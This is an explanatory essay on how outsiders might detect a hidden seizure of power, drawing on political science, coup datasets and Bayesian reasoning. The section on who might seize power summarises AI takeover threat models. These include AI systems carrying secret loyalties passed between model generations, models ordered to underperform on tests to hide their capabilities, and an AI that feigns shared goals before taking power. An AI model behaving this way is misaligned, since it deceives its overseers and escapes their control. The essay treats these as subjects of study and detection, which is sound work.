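# How outsiders could tell that power has already been seized while ordinary life continues

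## What a hidden seizure of power is, and how evidence bears on it

A hidden seizure of power is a decisive concentration of power that leaves the visible routines and institutions of ordinary life running. Shops open, courts sit, newspapers appear and elections take place on schedule, but one person, faction or AI system has the final word, and nobody outside the controlling group can remove or overrule it by constitutional means. Political scientists who study modern dictatorships have long worried about something like this. More recently, AI researchers have taken it up because they expect advanced AI to reduce the number of people a takeover requires, possibly to zero. Both groups face the problem that the things outsiders can check most easily look much the same whether or not anyone has seized power.

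Rome under Augustus is an old illustration. Tacitus, the Roman historian, wrote that after the civil wars Augustus dropped the title of triumvir, presented himself as a consul content with a tribune's authority, and by degrees gathered the functions of the Senate, the magistrates and the laws into his own hands. Late in the reign, on Tacitus's account, the capital was calm and officials had the same titles as before. Hardly anyone alive had seen the Republic at work. A visitor who asked whether Rome still had consuls would have got a truthful yes. The change lay in where people looked for decisions, which was to the emperor. (Tacitus was writing about a century later, when the outcome was no longer in doubt.)

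### Bad government, backsliding and open coups

A government may be corrupt, incompetent or unfair to its opponents and still leave office when it loses an election, which means its citizens can get rid of it. Democratic backsliding is a decline in a state's democratic quality that elected leaders usually cause. It comes in degrees and can stop or reverse. Backsliding may end in a hidden seizure of power, but a seizure can also happen without it. For example, a patron who secretly controls enough ministers can run a country without weakening its courts or newspapers.

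An open coup is much easier to recognise than a hidden seizure of power. When the Chilean military overthrew President Salvador Allende on 11 September 1973, it was obvious to people in Santiago. The coup ended what *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) counts as 46 years of democratic rule. The main coup datasets cover only overt attempts, so they omit most hidden seizures.

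The closest category in political science is competitive authoritarianism, a regime with real elections in which the incumbent abuses state power to gain an unfair advantage. *Democratic Resilience in the United States* describes it as a democratic façade in front of power that neither constitutional checks nor the electorate can hold to account. This is very close to a hidden seizure of power, but an incumbent who can still lose an election has not completed one, and it is often hard to tell from outside whether he can still lose.

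### Why a collapse could go unnoticed

The Cornell political scientist Thomas Pepinsky, in *Everyday Authoritarianism is Boring and Tolerable* (2017), used Malaysia to show that life under authoritarian rule can be quite ordinary. One coalition had governed for six decades without losing a general election. The government could detain people without trial, and corporate allies of the political elite owned most of the media. Freedom House, which rates political liberties around the world, considered Malaysia "Partly Free", and one academic dataset coded it as a civilian dictatorship. Yet people went to work, griped about taxes and worried about getting their children into good schools, and the army stayed in its barracks. Pepinsky concluded that people learn they have lost their democracy when the elections they take part in can no longer produce political change.

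That test is hard to apply. An election that changes nothing may only mean that the voters liked the government, and "can no longer" is a claim about what would happen if they didn't. In May 2018, sixteen months after Pepinsky's post, the Malaysian coalition lost a general election and left office, so its six decades of victories had not shown that defeat was impossible.

In *If American Democracy Collapsed, You Almost Certainly Wouldn't Notice It* (2020), Pepinsky argues that powerful people in the United States refrain from grabbing office because American politicians seek power through elections and everyone agrees to accept that method, not because the Constitution forbids it. Following Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter, he defines a regime as the patterns that determine who gets into the top positions of government and how. Written laws help by giving everyone common expectations,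 but they constrain people only as long as people behave as if they do. So a democracy collapses when people stop behaving that way, even if no new law or election result marks the moment.

Pepinsky thinks democracy itself makes the moment of collapse harder to spot. Challenges to the system usually stay out of sight, and when one surfaces, everybody handles it through courts and procedures as though these were binding. The same lawsuit may be routine or may mark the end of the regime. He imagines a national party declaring that Massachusetts ran an illegitimate presidential election and that its electoral votes should not count, and asks what, or rather who, would stop it. He also distinguishes collapse from erosion and dysfunction, and leaves open whether symptoms of decline predict collapse. That is a problem for anyone trying to detect a seizure of power, because decline is much easier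 to measure.

In *Everyday Authoritarianism is Maddening and Stupid* (2025), Pepinsky revised part of his argument. He still held that most people would tolerate authoritarian rule, but wrote that he had been wrong about how visible the end of democracy would be. His evidence came from the first weeks of the second Trump administration. In one case, by his account, the administration forced prosecutors to dismiss corruption charges against New York's mayor in exchange for a political favour, and the mayor then talked about it on television with a senior official.

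The correction applies only to the acts, which Pepinsky shows were public. People who had watched the same acts still disagreed about what they amounted to. Steven Levitsky, a Harvard political scientist who helped to develop the idea of competitive authoritarianism, described two camps of Americans to an audience at Harvard Kennedy School (2025), one sure that their democracy could not be under threat and the other sure that it was already lost. So "hidden" describes where power lies, not the individual acts, which may well be on the evening news.

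### Who might seize power

Seizing power takes the fewest steps for a leader who already holds office. When such a leader illegally takes more power than the office carries, it is a self-coup, and it can happen without a shot or an announcement. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) describes how such rulers now operate. Many came to office through elections and kept up the appearance of democracy while covertly subverting its institutions. They harass particular activists, accuse them of invented crimes and encourage them to emigrate, rather than jailing thousands. When they kill, they try to conceal their responsibility. According to Guriev and Treisman, they also co-opt or censor the informed members of the elite, who are the people an outsider would most like to ask.

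A hidden patron controls officials through bribes, appointments or ownership, without holding office. Political scientists call this state capture when the patron is a private group, but a foreign government could also be the patron. The officials still hold their posts lawfully, so checking their credentials would not reveal who controls them.

AI adds further candidates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, names three possible sources of an AI-enabled military power grab: a country's enemies, people at the companies that build its forces, and those already in political power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest account of how it might happen. It starts from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, whose refusals to cooperate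 have historically been a crucial check on power. AI that surpasses human experts and can also run robots would remove that dependence. The paper describes three routes to a coup.

One route is AI loyal only to an institution's leaders. A head of state replaces soldiers or officials with systems that put his orders first. He need not be plotting anything at the time, because obedient staff are useful to any leader. In one of Forethought's examples, an army under pressure from a rival buys robots that follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which takes priority when the two conflict. This route is partly visible, since a government can hardly replace its workforce unnoticed, but each step has a respectable justification.

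AI systems with secret loyalties appear to serve their institution but actually serve someone else. Forethought thinks the most likely culprit is an executive at a leading AI company. In this scenario, the executive has an obedient AI workforce build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of models. Those models build it into their successors, and an army eventually buys later models that carry it. By then, the decisive act took place several generations earlier inside a private company, and perhaps no other human ever knew of it. Whether auditors could detect such a loyalty is a separate technical question.

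A few people with exclusive access to advanced AI could seize power even if no government deploys AI widely, because they would have far better capabilities in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking than everyone else. Rising costs, faster progress for whoever leads and government centralisation could all reduce the number of frontier projects. Within each project, security rules and the automation of research could reduce the number of people with full access. Those people could also hide their AI's capabilities, for instance by ordering a model to do badly on tests.

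Forethought works through five scenarios that reach a coup. In each, the preparation is hidden but the ending is public, such as robots surrounding the White House, drones patrolling the capital, or a president disbanding the legislature. A hidden seizure is roughly one of these scenarios without the public last step. It isn't obvious why someone with that much force would take that step, since he could leave the legislature in session and overrule it when it mattered. Strikes and civil disobedience might otherwise push him into the open, but they would lose much of their effect once AI did the work.

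An AI system might also be the one to seize power. Forethought mentions that people might stage a coup with AI that only pretends to share their goals and later takes power from them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* compares an AI takeover to a covert human conspiracy, with few detectable signs beforehand and little time to prepare. Gradual disempowerment would not require any person or AI to seize power. People would lose influence step by step as AI took over the work that made institutions depend on them.

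### The day of takeover and the point of no return

Detecting a seizure of power is most useful while people can still respond. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argued that the date that matters is when people lose the ability to change the outcome much, which may come years before any AI holds political control. Three of his examples show how this could happen before anyone has taken over. In one, a superhuman system is still confined, but nobody knows how to give it safe goals and rival developers will soon release their own. In another, weak AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to restrain them. In a third, AI persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that nobody can get a government to take the danger seriously. Kokotajlo allowed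 that people might lose their influence gradually over several years, and that the loss might already have begun.

The point of no return depends on the means available to whoever is trying to reverse the seizure. It may be too late for a protest movement but not for an army or a foreign creditor. Political will can also come back. *AI Timelines and Points of No Return*, a 2025 discussion on the forum LessWrong, considered a "soft" point of no return, after which people could still switch the AI off but would no longer have the geopolitical will to do so. A commenter objected that political will fluctuates, so it is unclear in what sense anyone has passed a point of no return.

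The two dates can also come in the opposite order. Levitsky told the Harvard Kennedy School audience that the United States was already living under a form of authoritarianism, but one that "can be reversed" and probably would be. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues, about AI, that concentrated power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available correction mechanisms fail. A seizure can therefore be decisive without being permanent, so there can be good reason to look for one that is already complete.

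### What an observation is worth

Intelligence analysts can use Bayes' theorem to weigh evidence about a concealed adversary. Jack Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* (1972) describes trials of the method in which he took part as a CIA analyst. The rule is R = P × L, where P is the odds of a hypothesis before a new piece of evidence, R is the odds afterwards, and L is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If foreign troops are twice as likely to move to a border when war is imminent as when it isn't, L is 2 and a troop movement doubles the odds that war is imminent. Evidence that is equally likely in both cases has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, however dramatic it looks.

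Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 1% chance that someone has seized power in a given country, which is odds of 1 to 99. The figures in the table are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any others.

| Observation | Chance if someone has seized power | Chance if nobody has | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a seizure afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open shops and scheduled elections | 95% | 99% | 0.96 | just under 1% |
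| A strong indicator | 60% | 3% | 20 | about 17% |
| The same indicator when the seizer suppresses nine in ten of its appearances | 6% | 3% | 2 | about 2% |

Open shops do not change the outsider's estimate. The strong indicator raises the odds of a hidden seizure to 20 to 99, or about 17%, which is enough to justify a serious investigation but far from proof. Suppression removes almost all of the indicator's value by cutting its ratio to 2. Partisans who raise the same alarm after every lost vote could weaken it just as much by making it common in free states. If it appears in 30% of them, the ratio is again 2.

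Suppression also makes the absence of an indicator weaker evidence that power hasn't been seized. An outsider who trusts the indicator and doesn't see it will put the chance of not seeing it at 40% if power has been seized and 97% if it hasn't, and so lower his estimate of a seizure from 1% to about 0.4%. But if a seizer would suppress the indicator, the first figure should be 94%, and his estimate should barely change.

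Likelihood ratios multiply only when the items of evidence are independent. Two independent indicators with a ratio of 20 each would raise the probability from 1% to about 80%. If both come from the same source, such as a leaked memo or a defector quoted in several newspapers, the second adds nothing and the probability rises only to about 17%.

Zlotnick found a subtler form of the problem in the period before an invasion. After weeks of threats and military alerts, analysts who still expect no invasion have usually come to believe that the big power is trying to intimidate its neighbour and will stop short of war. Troops moving to the border fit that belief about as well as they fit a coming invasion, so the ratio is close to 1 and the evidence looks telling only in hindsight. The hypothesis that nobody has seized power is equally broad. It includes governments that fight dirty but would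 still leave if they lost, and a purge of prosecutors would not be surprising under such a government. Zlotnick also noticed that analysts who thought Soviet missiles in Cuba implausible tended to disbelieve refugees who reported seeing them. An outsider who starts with a 1% probability that power has been seized, and then dismisses a witness because a seizure is so unlikely, is counting that low probability twice.

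### Before and after

A warning indicator is an observation which suggests that someone is preparing a seizure or carrying one out. An after-the-fact indicator can still reveal a seizure once it is complete. Many warning indicators work only for a time. When a president replaces civil servants with AI that answers to him, some of them may resign in protest, and outsiders can count the resignations. Once the last civil servant has gone, the count falls to zero, as it would if the staff were content. Pepinsky's test of whether elections can still produce change gives little warning, but outsiders can use it for as long as the ruler keeps holding elections. Charbel-Raphaël (2024) argued in *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction from AI?* that humanity might pass the point of no return without realising it, and that any useful warning has to come before then. Late evidence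 is also useful if the seizure can still be undone.

The value of any kind of evidence depends on three questions. Does it distinguish a seized state from a free one, with a likelihood ratio far from 1? Does it still do so when the seizer knows about it and can tamper with it? Does it reach people who can act on it? The third question is easy to neglect because it isn't about probability. Guriev and Treisman's autocrats can tolerate an elite that knows the truth if they have bought it off or silenced it. Pepinsky complained in 2025 that the administration had hidden nothing and had faced no consequences.

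## How theorists say power can be detected

In the 1950s American social scientists began a long argument about how to find out who really runs a place. They mostly studied cities, such as New Haven, where nobody suspected a seizure of power, but they faced a mild form of the same problem because the people with the titles might not be the people who decide. *The Concept of Power* (1957), by the Yale political scientist Robert Dahl, gave the argument its most exact definition of power: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. By this definition, a man on a street corner who orders drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, even though they all comply, because they would have kept right anyway, while a policeman who sends them down a side street does have power over them.

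### Dahl's measure

Dahl defined the amount of A's power over B, with respect to an action x, as M = p₁ − p₂. Here p₁ is the probability that B does x when A acts to bring it about, and p₂ is the probability that B does x when A does nothing. If the Senate has a 0.4 chance of raising taxes after the president calls for a tax increase on television, and a 0.1 chance otherwise, M is 0.3.

Suppose a newspaper suspects that a businessman secretly controls the minister who grants mining licences. The businessman calls the minister about 50 applications, and the minister grants 45 of them. The minister grants only 15 of 50 similar applications that the businessman doesn't call about. Then M = 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, which is a lot of power over licences. Like the likelihood ratio, M requires both probabilities, because the 45 grants alone would prove nothing: a generous minister might have approved 90%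 of applications anyway.

Dahl added that for A to have power over B, A must have some connection to B and must act before B responds, so the order of events can be evidence of power. He imagined a company whose president appears to be in charge because everyone instantly complies with each policy he announces. An investigator then learns that the head of sales proposed each policy to the president first, which suggests that the head of sales may hold the power. Dahl thought that outsiders could learn a great deal about who was in charge of the Soviet Union from a full record of when each leader revealed his position on various issues. However, someone who had seized power and knew about such a record could hide his control by letting his puppets speak first.

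### When nobody has to give an order

With two colleagues, Dahl tried to rank 34 US senators by their influence on Senate votes between 1946 and 1954. They needed a record of what each senator did before a vote, but none existed, so they used the votes themselves and compared senators in pairs. If measures passed more often when George voted for them and Knowland against than when the two swapped sides, they ranked George as more powerful. This works only if the two men sometimes want different things. The same limit applies to the businessman. If he has wanted every licence approved, and the minister has approved nearly all of them, there are no cases in which he wanted a refusal, so there is no second approval rate to subtract from the first.

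Dahl also saw that his method could make a follower look like a leader. A senator with no views of his own, who guesses how the majority will vote and joins it, would rank at the top. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon.

Outsiders face the opposite problem when officials anticipate a ruler's wishes. Suppose the minister learns which applicants the businessman likes and approves 90% of their applications whether or not he calls. Then p₁ and p₂ are both 0.9 and M is zero, although the businessman's control is tighter than before. A count of Augustus's commands late in his reign would likewise have missed most of his power, because officials already looked to him.

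David Baldwin writes in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that Dahl changed his definition of power in 1976 to deal with anticipation. Following his student Jack Nagel, Dahl made A's preferences, rather than A's actions, the cause of what B does. An outsider would then compare how often the minister approves the licences that the businessman wants approved with how often he approves those the businessman wants refused. If the minister approves 90% of the first and 10% of the second, the difference is 0.8, even if the two men never speak. But the outsider has to know what the businessman wants, which someone who rules in secret has good reason to hide. And if the businessman only wants what the minister would have done anyway, there is still nothing to observe.

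### Offices, reputations and decisions

The simplest way to identify powerful people is to list who holds the top posts. Social scientists call this the positional method and associate it with C. Wright Mills's *The Power Elite* (1956), though the sociologist G. William Domhoff points out that Mills also used other methods. It can show that a president's relatives have taken over the ministries, but it misses a patron who holds no office. In Augustus's Rome, it would have identified the two consuls but missed that Augustus ruled.

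Another way, the reputational method, is to ask people who ought to know who holds power. In Atlanta, Floyd Hunter gave local leaders a list of forty people and asked which ten they would choose to decide on a project that needed the backing of the city's leaders. He inferred from their answers that power formed a pyramid, with a few men at the top making the key decisions. Dahl objected that Hunter's question did not separate taxes, schools and new industry, so the same answers could have come from a city where different people led on each. The method is attractive for detecting a hidden seizure because it can find a patron who holds no official title. But it depends on well-informed insiders, whom autocrats co-opt or censor in Guriev and Treisman's account.

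Dahl preferred to study decisions. In *Who Governs?* (1961) he examined urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations in New Haven. According to Baldwin, he judged the people who successfully initiated proposals to be the most influential. These were different people in each area, so Dahl concluded that no single elite ran the city. He had already criticized Mills and Hunter for not testing their theories against an array of specific cases. Domhoff thinks this criticism turned a dispute about who rules America into one about method, and says that Dahl's probability equations "never proved useful".

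Even so, Dahl (1958) observed in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* that the belief that "they" run things can take a form that is virtually impossible to disprove. If the visible leaders turn out not to be a ruling elite, a believer can claim that a covert group is behind them, and then another group behind that one. So anyone who alleges a hidden seizure needs to name the suspected rulers in advance and say which decisions would count against the claim.

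### Issues that never come up

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in 1962 that someone who studies only decisions will miss the people who prevent decisions. For example, a company that keeps pollution off the city council's agenda never has to win a vote on it. (Baldwin thinks this criticism fits one of the six measures of influence in *Who Governs?* better than it fits Dahl's concept of power, which was broad enough to include agenda control.) On this view, an outsider should look for widely shared grievances that no official body takes up, and for proposals that disappear before a vote.

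Every government leaves most possible issues alone. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objected that Bachrach and Baratz had failed to separate issues that someone covertly suppresses from issues that a community's general biases keep out of politics. Only covert suppression points to a hidden ruler. A missing issue is therefore almost no evidence of one unless the outsider also knows, for example, that the legislature debated it every year until a particular minister arrived, or that similar countries debate it constantly.

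Steven Lukes went further in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). He argued that power can also shape what people want, so that they have no grievance to suppress. An outsider who follows Lukes has to work out what people would want if nobody had influenced them, and whether their opinions shift when the influence starts or stops. This is very hard. One of Lukes's examples was the steelworkers of Gary, Indiana, who put up with dangerously polluted air. Baldwin points out that Lukes kept assuming the workers could have cleaner air without losing their jobs. If they couldn't, they might have understood their own interests. Lukes conceded in 2005 that people's interests are multiple and often conflict. Contented citizens of a free state may behave the same way as successfully manipulated citizens of a seized one, and when nobody has noticed a seizure, many citizens could be of either kind.

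### Whose preferences policy follows

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, is the best-known attempt to measure influence across a whole country. They used Americans' answers to 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about whether they favoured a specific change in federal policy. For each question, Gilens had estimated support among people at the middle and at the 90th percentile of the income distribution, and had searched news reports and government records to see whether the change happened within four years. The paper also compared the number of powerful interest groups for and against each change.

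When Gilens and Page tested the preferences of average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups one at a time, each predicted policy. When they put all three into one regression, the coefficient for average citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The coefficient for affluent citizens fell only from 0.81 to 0.76, and that for interest groups from 0.59 to 0.56. With the other variables held constant, a change had about an 18% chance of happening if one in five affluent people favoured it and about a 45% chance if four in five did. For average citizens, the chance stayed at around 30% however many of them favoured the change. Dahl's subtraction, with preferences in place of actions, therefore gives 0.27 for the affluent and roughly zero for average citizens.

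The method also partly addresses Bachrach and Baratz's objection, because the surveys asked about many proposals that Congress never seriously considered. But Gilens and Page could not tell whether politicians had refused to consider a proposal or had considered and rejected it. Their three variables together explained only about 7% of the variation in policy outcomes.

The main difficulty is that middle-income and affluent Americans usually agree. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, re-examined the same 1,779 questions and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on 1,594 of them (89.6%). When two groups' preferences are this similar, it is hard to tell by regression which group politicians are following. On the other 185 questions, the affluent got their way 98 times and the middle-income group 87 times. Changes that only the affluent favoured passed 37% of the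 time, against 26% for changes that only the middle-income group favoured. By the rule Dahl used to compare pairs of senators, the affluent are more powerful, but they are far from running the country.

Gilens and Page had allowed that ordinary people often get what they want, as long as the affluent want it too. The political scientist Peter Enns had argued that policy ends up about where it would if politicians followed the middle and ignored the affluent. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* (2015) that getting what you want in this way isn't influence, but Enns stood by his conclusion in *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015). On Dahl's definition Gilens is right, since people who would have got the same policy even if they had wanted something else have had no effect on it. But their agreement with the affluent also hides their lack of power from them, so a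 ruler who happens to want what the public wants can go for years without arousing suspicion.

The dispute took a new turn in May 2026. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argued that researchers had misled themselves by keeping only the policies on which income groups' support differed. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires …”?* (2026), discussed the argument with Enns on his blog, where a reader illustrated the problem with four invented policies. Suppose politicians give equal weight to rich and poor:

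| Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Chance that the policy passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 70% | 50% |
| 70% | 30% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% |

Across the whole table, policies that the poor like are more likely to pass. In the two middle rows, where rich and poor differ, the chance is 50% whether 30% or 70% of the poor approve, so the poor seem to have no influence, and by the same reasoning the rich seem to have none either. But two opposed groups that each win half the time share power, and a researcher who looks only for a correlation within those cases will mistake this for powerlessness.

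Enns thinks his result overturns the near-zero estimate of average citizens' influence. It does not show that the groups have equal influence, because he too found that policies were more likely to pass when the affluent liked them more than others did, though he doubts that this amounts to an advantage. He and Gelman agreed that the data cannot settle how much influence the very rich have. The "affluent" in Gilens and Page had a household income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. A tenth of the population is far too large to be a hidden ruler, and an unequal but free country could easily have produced Gilens and Page's result.

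Changes over time may be more informative. Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Xu (2025) studied the US Congress before and after *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court decision that gave wealthy people more scope to finance campaigns. The top 1% of donors increased their share of electoral giving 2.7 times. Legislators began to vote more in line with the preferences of the wealthy, especially on bills where richer and poorer people disagreed. Nobody seized power in this case, and the means of influence were public, but outsiders could make the same comparison around the date of a suspected seizure. If an official starts to vote against his own record, always in the same person's favour, that is better evidence of control than if he had agreed with that person all along.

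### When the suspect and the official disagree

The most useful cases are those in which the suspected ruler and the official decision-maker want different things. Suppose, with invented figures, that when the two agree, the official does what both want 95% of the time whether or not the suspect controls him. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so no number of these decisions would change the probability of control. When they disagree, suppose the official gives way 90% of the time if the suspect controls him and 30% of the time if the suspect is merely an effective lobbyist. Each time the official gives way, the odds of control would triple, and four independent instances would raise the probability from 1% to 45%. A single refusal would divide the odds by seven.

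To use such cases, outsiders need to know what both sides wanted before the decision. An official under control will say that he agreed all along, so his earlier votes and promises are better evidence than his explanation. The decision also has to matter to the suspect, because he could lose a few minor ones on purpose to look harmless. If he chooses the officials, he can appoint people who already share his views, which makes real disagreements rare. Outsiders may have to wait for a decision that he cannot arrange in advance and must win to keep his power, such as an election that would remove him or, if the suspect is an AI system, an order to stop.

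## Coup records and coup forecasts

Political scientists have tried to list every coup since the Second World War, and they use the lists to estimate how often coups happen and which countries are likely to have the next one. The lists may miss hidden seizures of power, so the estimates may be of limited use to an outsider who suspects one. Before anyone can list an event, someone has to notice it and decide what to call it, and both are hard when the people who seized power have kept quiet about it.

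### Why a hidden seizure is not a coup

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), by Powell and Thyne, defines a coup attempt as an "illegal and overt" attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the sitting executive. Many researchers use this definition. Powell and Thyne gathered 2,141 possible coups from 14 earlier studies and identified 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of them successful.

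"Overt" means that somebody made a visible move to claim power. The word excludes rumours, plots that never got under way, and conspiracies that came to light only as allegations at a trial. Powell and Thyne had good reasons to exclude these, because news organisations often ignore plots and governments invent them to justify repression. But a hidden seizure involves no visible move either, so it is not a coup by this definition, however complete it is.

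The requirement that the plotters try to unseat the executive excludes more cases. In December 1964 South Vietnam's military leaders dissolved the provisional legislature and arrested political leaders but left President Phan Khac Suu in his post, so Powell and Thyne did not count it. They also left out 52 cases in which a leader seized extra power for himself. A faction that gained control of a president and kept him in office would also fall outside the definition.

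Under Powell and Thyne's rule, a coup succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. The Soviet officials who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 therefore failed. Powell and Thyne rejected another test, whether the conspirators had installed a government of their choosing, because it requires knowing what the conspirators wanted. Their own rule is easy to apply. For example, on 29 August 2026 they provisionally recorded a coup attempt in Niger that had begun that day, and promised to add the outcome within a week. Outsiders could not start the seven-day count for a hidden seizure, because they would not know which day it began.

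### A wider definition and its corrections

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, covers more. It counts organised efforts to remove a national executive suddenly and irregularly, and efforts to displace the authority of the top level of any branch of government. The target must have real control over national policy, the threat must be credible, and the means must be illegal or irregular. The plotters may come from outside the state.

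The Center calls a plot a conspiracy if it is thwarted before the plotters act, an attempted coup if they act and fail, and a realized coup if they seize or remove the target's authority. The February 2026 version lists 1,161 events since 1945, of which 472 were realized coups, 408 were attempted coups and 281 were conspiracies. Every event needs at least two sources.

A faction that suddenly made a legislature powerless could meet this definition even if the legislature kept meeting. In practice, the requirement for two sources excludes any seizure that stays secret. The 281 conspiracies are listed because someone discovered them, and the Center has no way to add one that succeeded undiscovered.

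The Cline Center often revises its records of events long afterwards. In February 2024 it reclassified a December 2022 coup attempt in Brazil as a conspiracy and corrected the date of a coup in Tunisia. The Brazilian correction came fourteen months after the event and concerned a basic question, whether anybody had put the plan into action. Over the next two years the Center added 161 events. It found 113 of them by going back through other researchers' lists, including events that Powell and Thyne had discarded.

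Even an event watched around the world can take a long time to classify. People saw the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 live, but the Cline Center's *What Do We Call What Happened on January 6th?* answered "Maybe" to whether it was an attempted coup. Viewers could not see whether the attackers had organised in advance, or whether they wanted to change who governed or only to disrupt Congress for a day. The Center's *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022) explains that court documents and first-hand accounts had settled both points by late January. It took until December 2022, after sworn testimony to a congressional committee, for the Center to classify the attack as an attempted auto-coup (its term for a self-coup) as well as an attempted coup by dissidents. Much of this evidence came from courts and congressional committees, which someone who had successfully seized power might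 control.

### Self-coups and rulers behind the scenes

Some newer datasets come closer to recording hidden seizures of power. *The Varieties of Coups D’état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021) introduced Colpus, a dataset that separates coups that replace a leader but preserve the ruling coalition from coups that change the coalition. Poverty, which researchers had long considered a cause of coups, predicted only the coups that changed the coalition. Colpus also tracks who actually leads a regime, even if that person doesn't hold the top office. It can therefore include the overthrow of such a leader, but not the quiet process by which that leader gained power.

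Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, combined eight international datasets with original research and verified 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022. The existing datasets differed considerably in which events they included. Goldsmith counts only rapid and illegal power grabs, which leaves out leaders who take over gradually.

Zhu (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, instead studies leaders who get around the constitution to stay in office beyond their original term, even if each step is formally legal. Zhu calls this an autocoup and finds 83 attempts between 1945 and 2023, of which 64 (77%) succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coups. Incumbents can use the state's own courts, legislature and security services, and a constitutional amendment provokes less resistance than military force. The most common method, used in 37 attempts, was to change the rules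 on re-election.

In three of Zhu's cases the leader installed a figurehead. The constitution barred Vladimir Putin from another consecutive term as Russian president in 2008, so he backed Dmitry Medvedev for the post, became his prime minister and by most accounts went on running the country. This is close to a hidden seizure, although it was not well hidden. To avoid arbitrary judgements, Zhu counts such a case only if Archigos, a dataset of national leaders, lists the person behind the figurehead as the real leader. This rule leaves out any ruler who fooled the Archigos researchers. It also leaves out any ruler whose figurehead broke free, which is why all three recorded cases are successes.

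Zhu's focus on terms of office also excludes most of an earlier dataset of takeovers by incumbents. Zhu dropped 229 of its 279 cases because the leader had gained power without trying to stay in office longer. Only one of Zhu's 83 autocoups is a case of election rigging, because rigging is so hard to verify.

### What the newspapers missed

These lists also depend on news reports, and the *New York Times* supplied 77% of the sources that Powell and Thyne cited. To check for bias, they tested whether the alleged coups they couldn't verify came disproportionately from particular regions or periods, and found no statistically significant pattern. *Sourcing and Bias in the Study of Coups* (Ben Hammou, Powell and Sellers, 2023) points out a flaw in this check. If the earlier lists relied on the same Western sources, Powell and Thyne would have missed the same events as the earlier researchers.

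Ben Hammou and colleagues then compiled their own list for Syria, Jordan and Saudi Arabia between 1949 and 1968, without consulting the existing ones. They searched in Arabic as well as English, and read regional newspapers, memoirs, specialist histories and declassified British and American files. They found 62 events, of which 40 were plots or rumours. For the same countries and years, the two major datasets that include plots had six each. Neither had any for Saudi Arabia, where the new list has nine. In May 1955, the Saudi authorities uncovered a plan by army officers to kill members of the royal family and declare a republic. They tried and executed the plotters, but the main Western sources did not mention the plot.

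Western media had, however, reported all twelve of the successful coups the study found in Syria, as one would expect when a country suddenly has a new leader. A hidden seizure may succeed, but it gives foreign correspondents no new leader to write about, so its chances of being reported internationally are probably closer to those of a plot. Outsiders would do better to consult local newspapers and people who know the country well, but some of the study's best sources were memoirs and secret files that became available only long after the events.

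Local reports have their own bias, because a government may invent a plot as an excuse for a purge. In 1979, Saddam Hussein used allegations of a plot to remove his rivals in Iraq's ruling party. Turkish courts convicted more than 300 officers over the alleged "Sledgehammer" plot. Observers doubted the allegations in both cases. A government that announces it has foiled a coup may therefore be seizing power itself, but real plots also lead to arrests. The announcement is better evidence of a seizure if the people arrested have little in common except that they could have stopped the leader.

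### What people see on the day

Mali's coup of 18 August 2020 was easy to recognise within hours. *African coups in the COVID-19 era* (Chin and Kirkpatrick, 2023) describes how soldiers mutinied at a camp ten miles from the capital, drove into the city in pickup trucks, closed roads, arrested senior officials and surrounded the national television station. By evening they were holding the president and the prime minister, and around midnight the president resigned on television. The next day the officers dissolved the national assembly and announced a curfew.

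Plotters put troops in the streets to discourage resistance, take control of the broadcaster to tell everyone that they have won, and cut telephone and internet connections to make it harder for loyal units to coordinate. A captured leader cannot rally those units, and Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, found that coups between 1950 and 2017 were more likely to succeed when the plotters captured the incumbent.

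Someone who already controls the president and the generals does not need to send troops into the streets, replace the newsreader, cut the telephones or cancel the president's appointments. A hidden seizure need not produce any of these signs, so their absence is little evidence against one. A missing leader is a partial exception, because a president under someone else's control might appear in public less often or never speak unscripted, though an ill president might do the same. Outsiders do not have to rely on what they can see in the street. Intelligence services watch for longer lists of indicators, and share prices have sometimes moved before secret coups.

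The visible signs of even an open coup attempt can disappear within hours. At about 3 a.m. on 31 March 2021, an air force unit attacked the presidential palace in Niger. The attackers fled after half an hour of heavy gunfire, and by 10 a.m. the situation appeared normal. When Chin and Kirkpatrick wrote about it nearly two years later, the alleged leader's motives and accomplices were still unknown.

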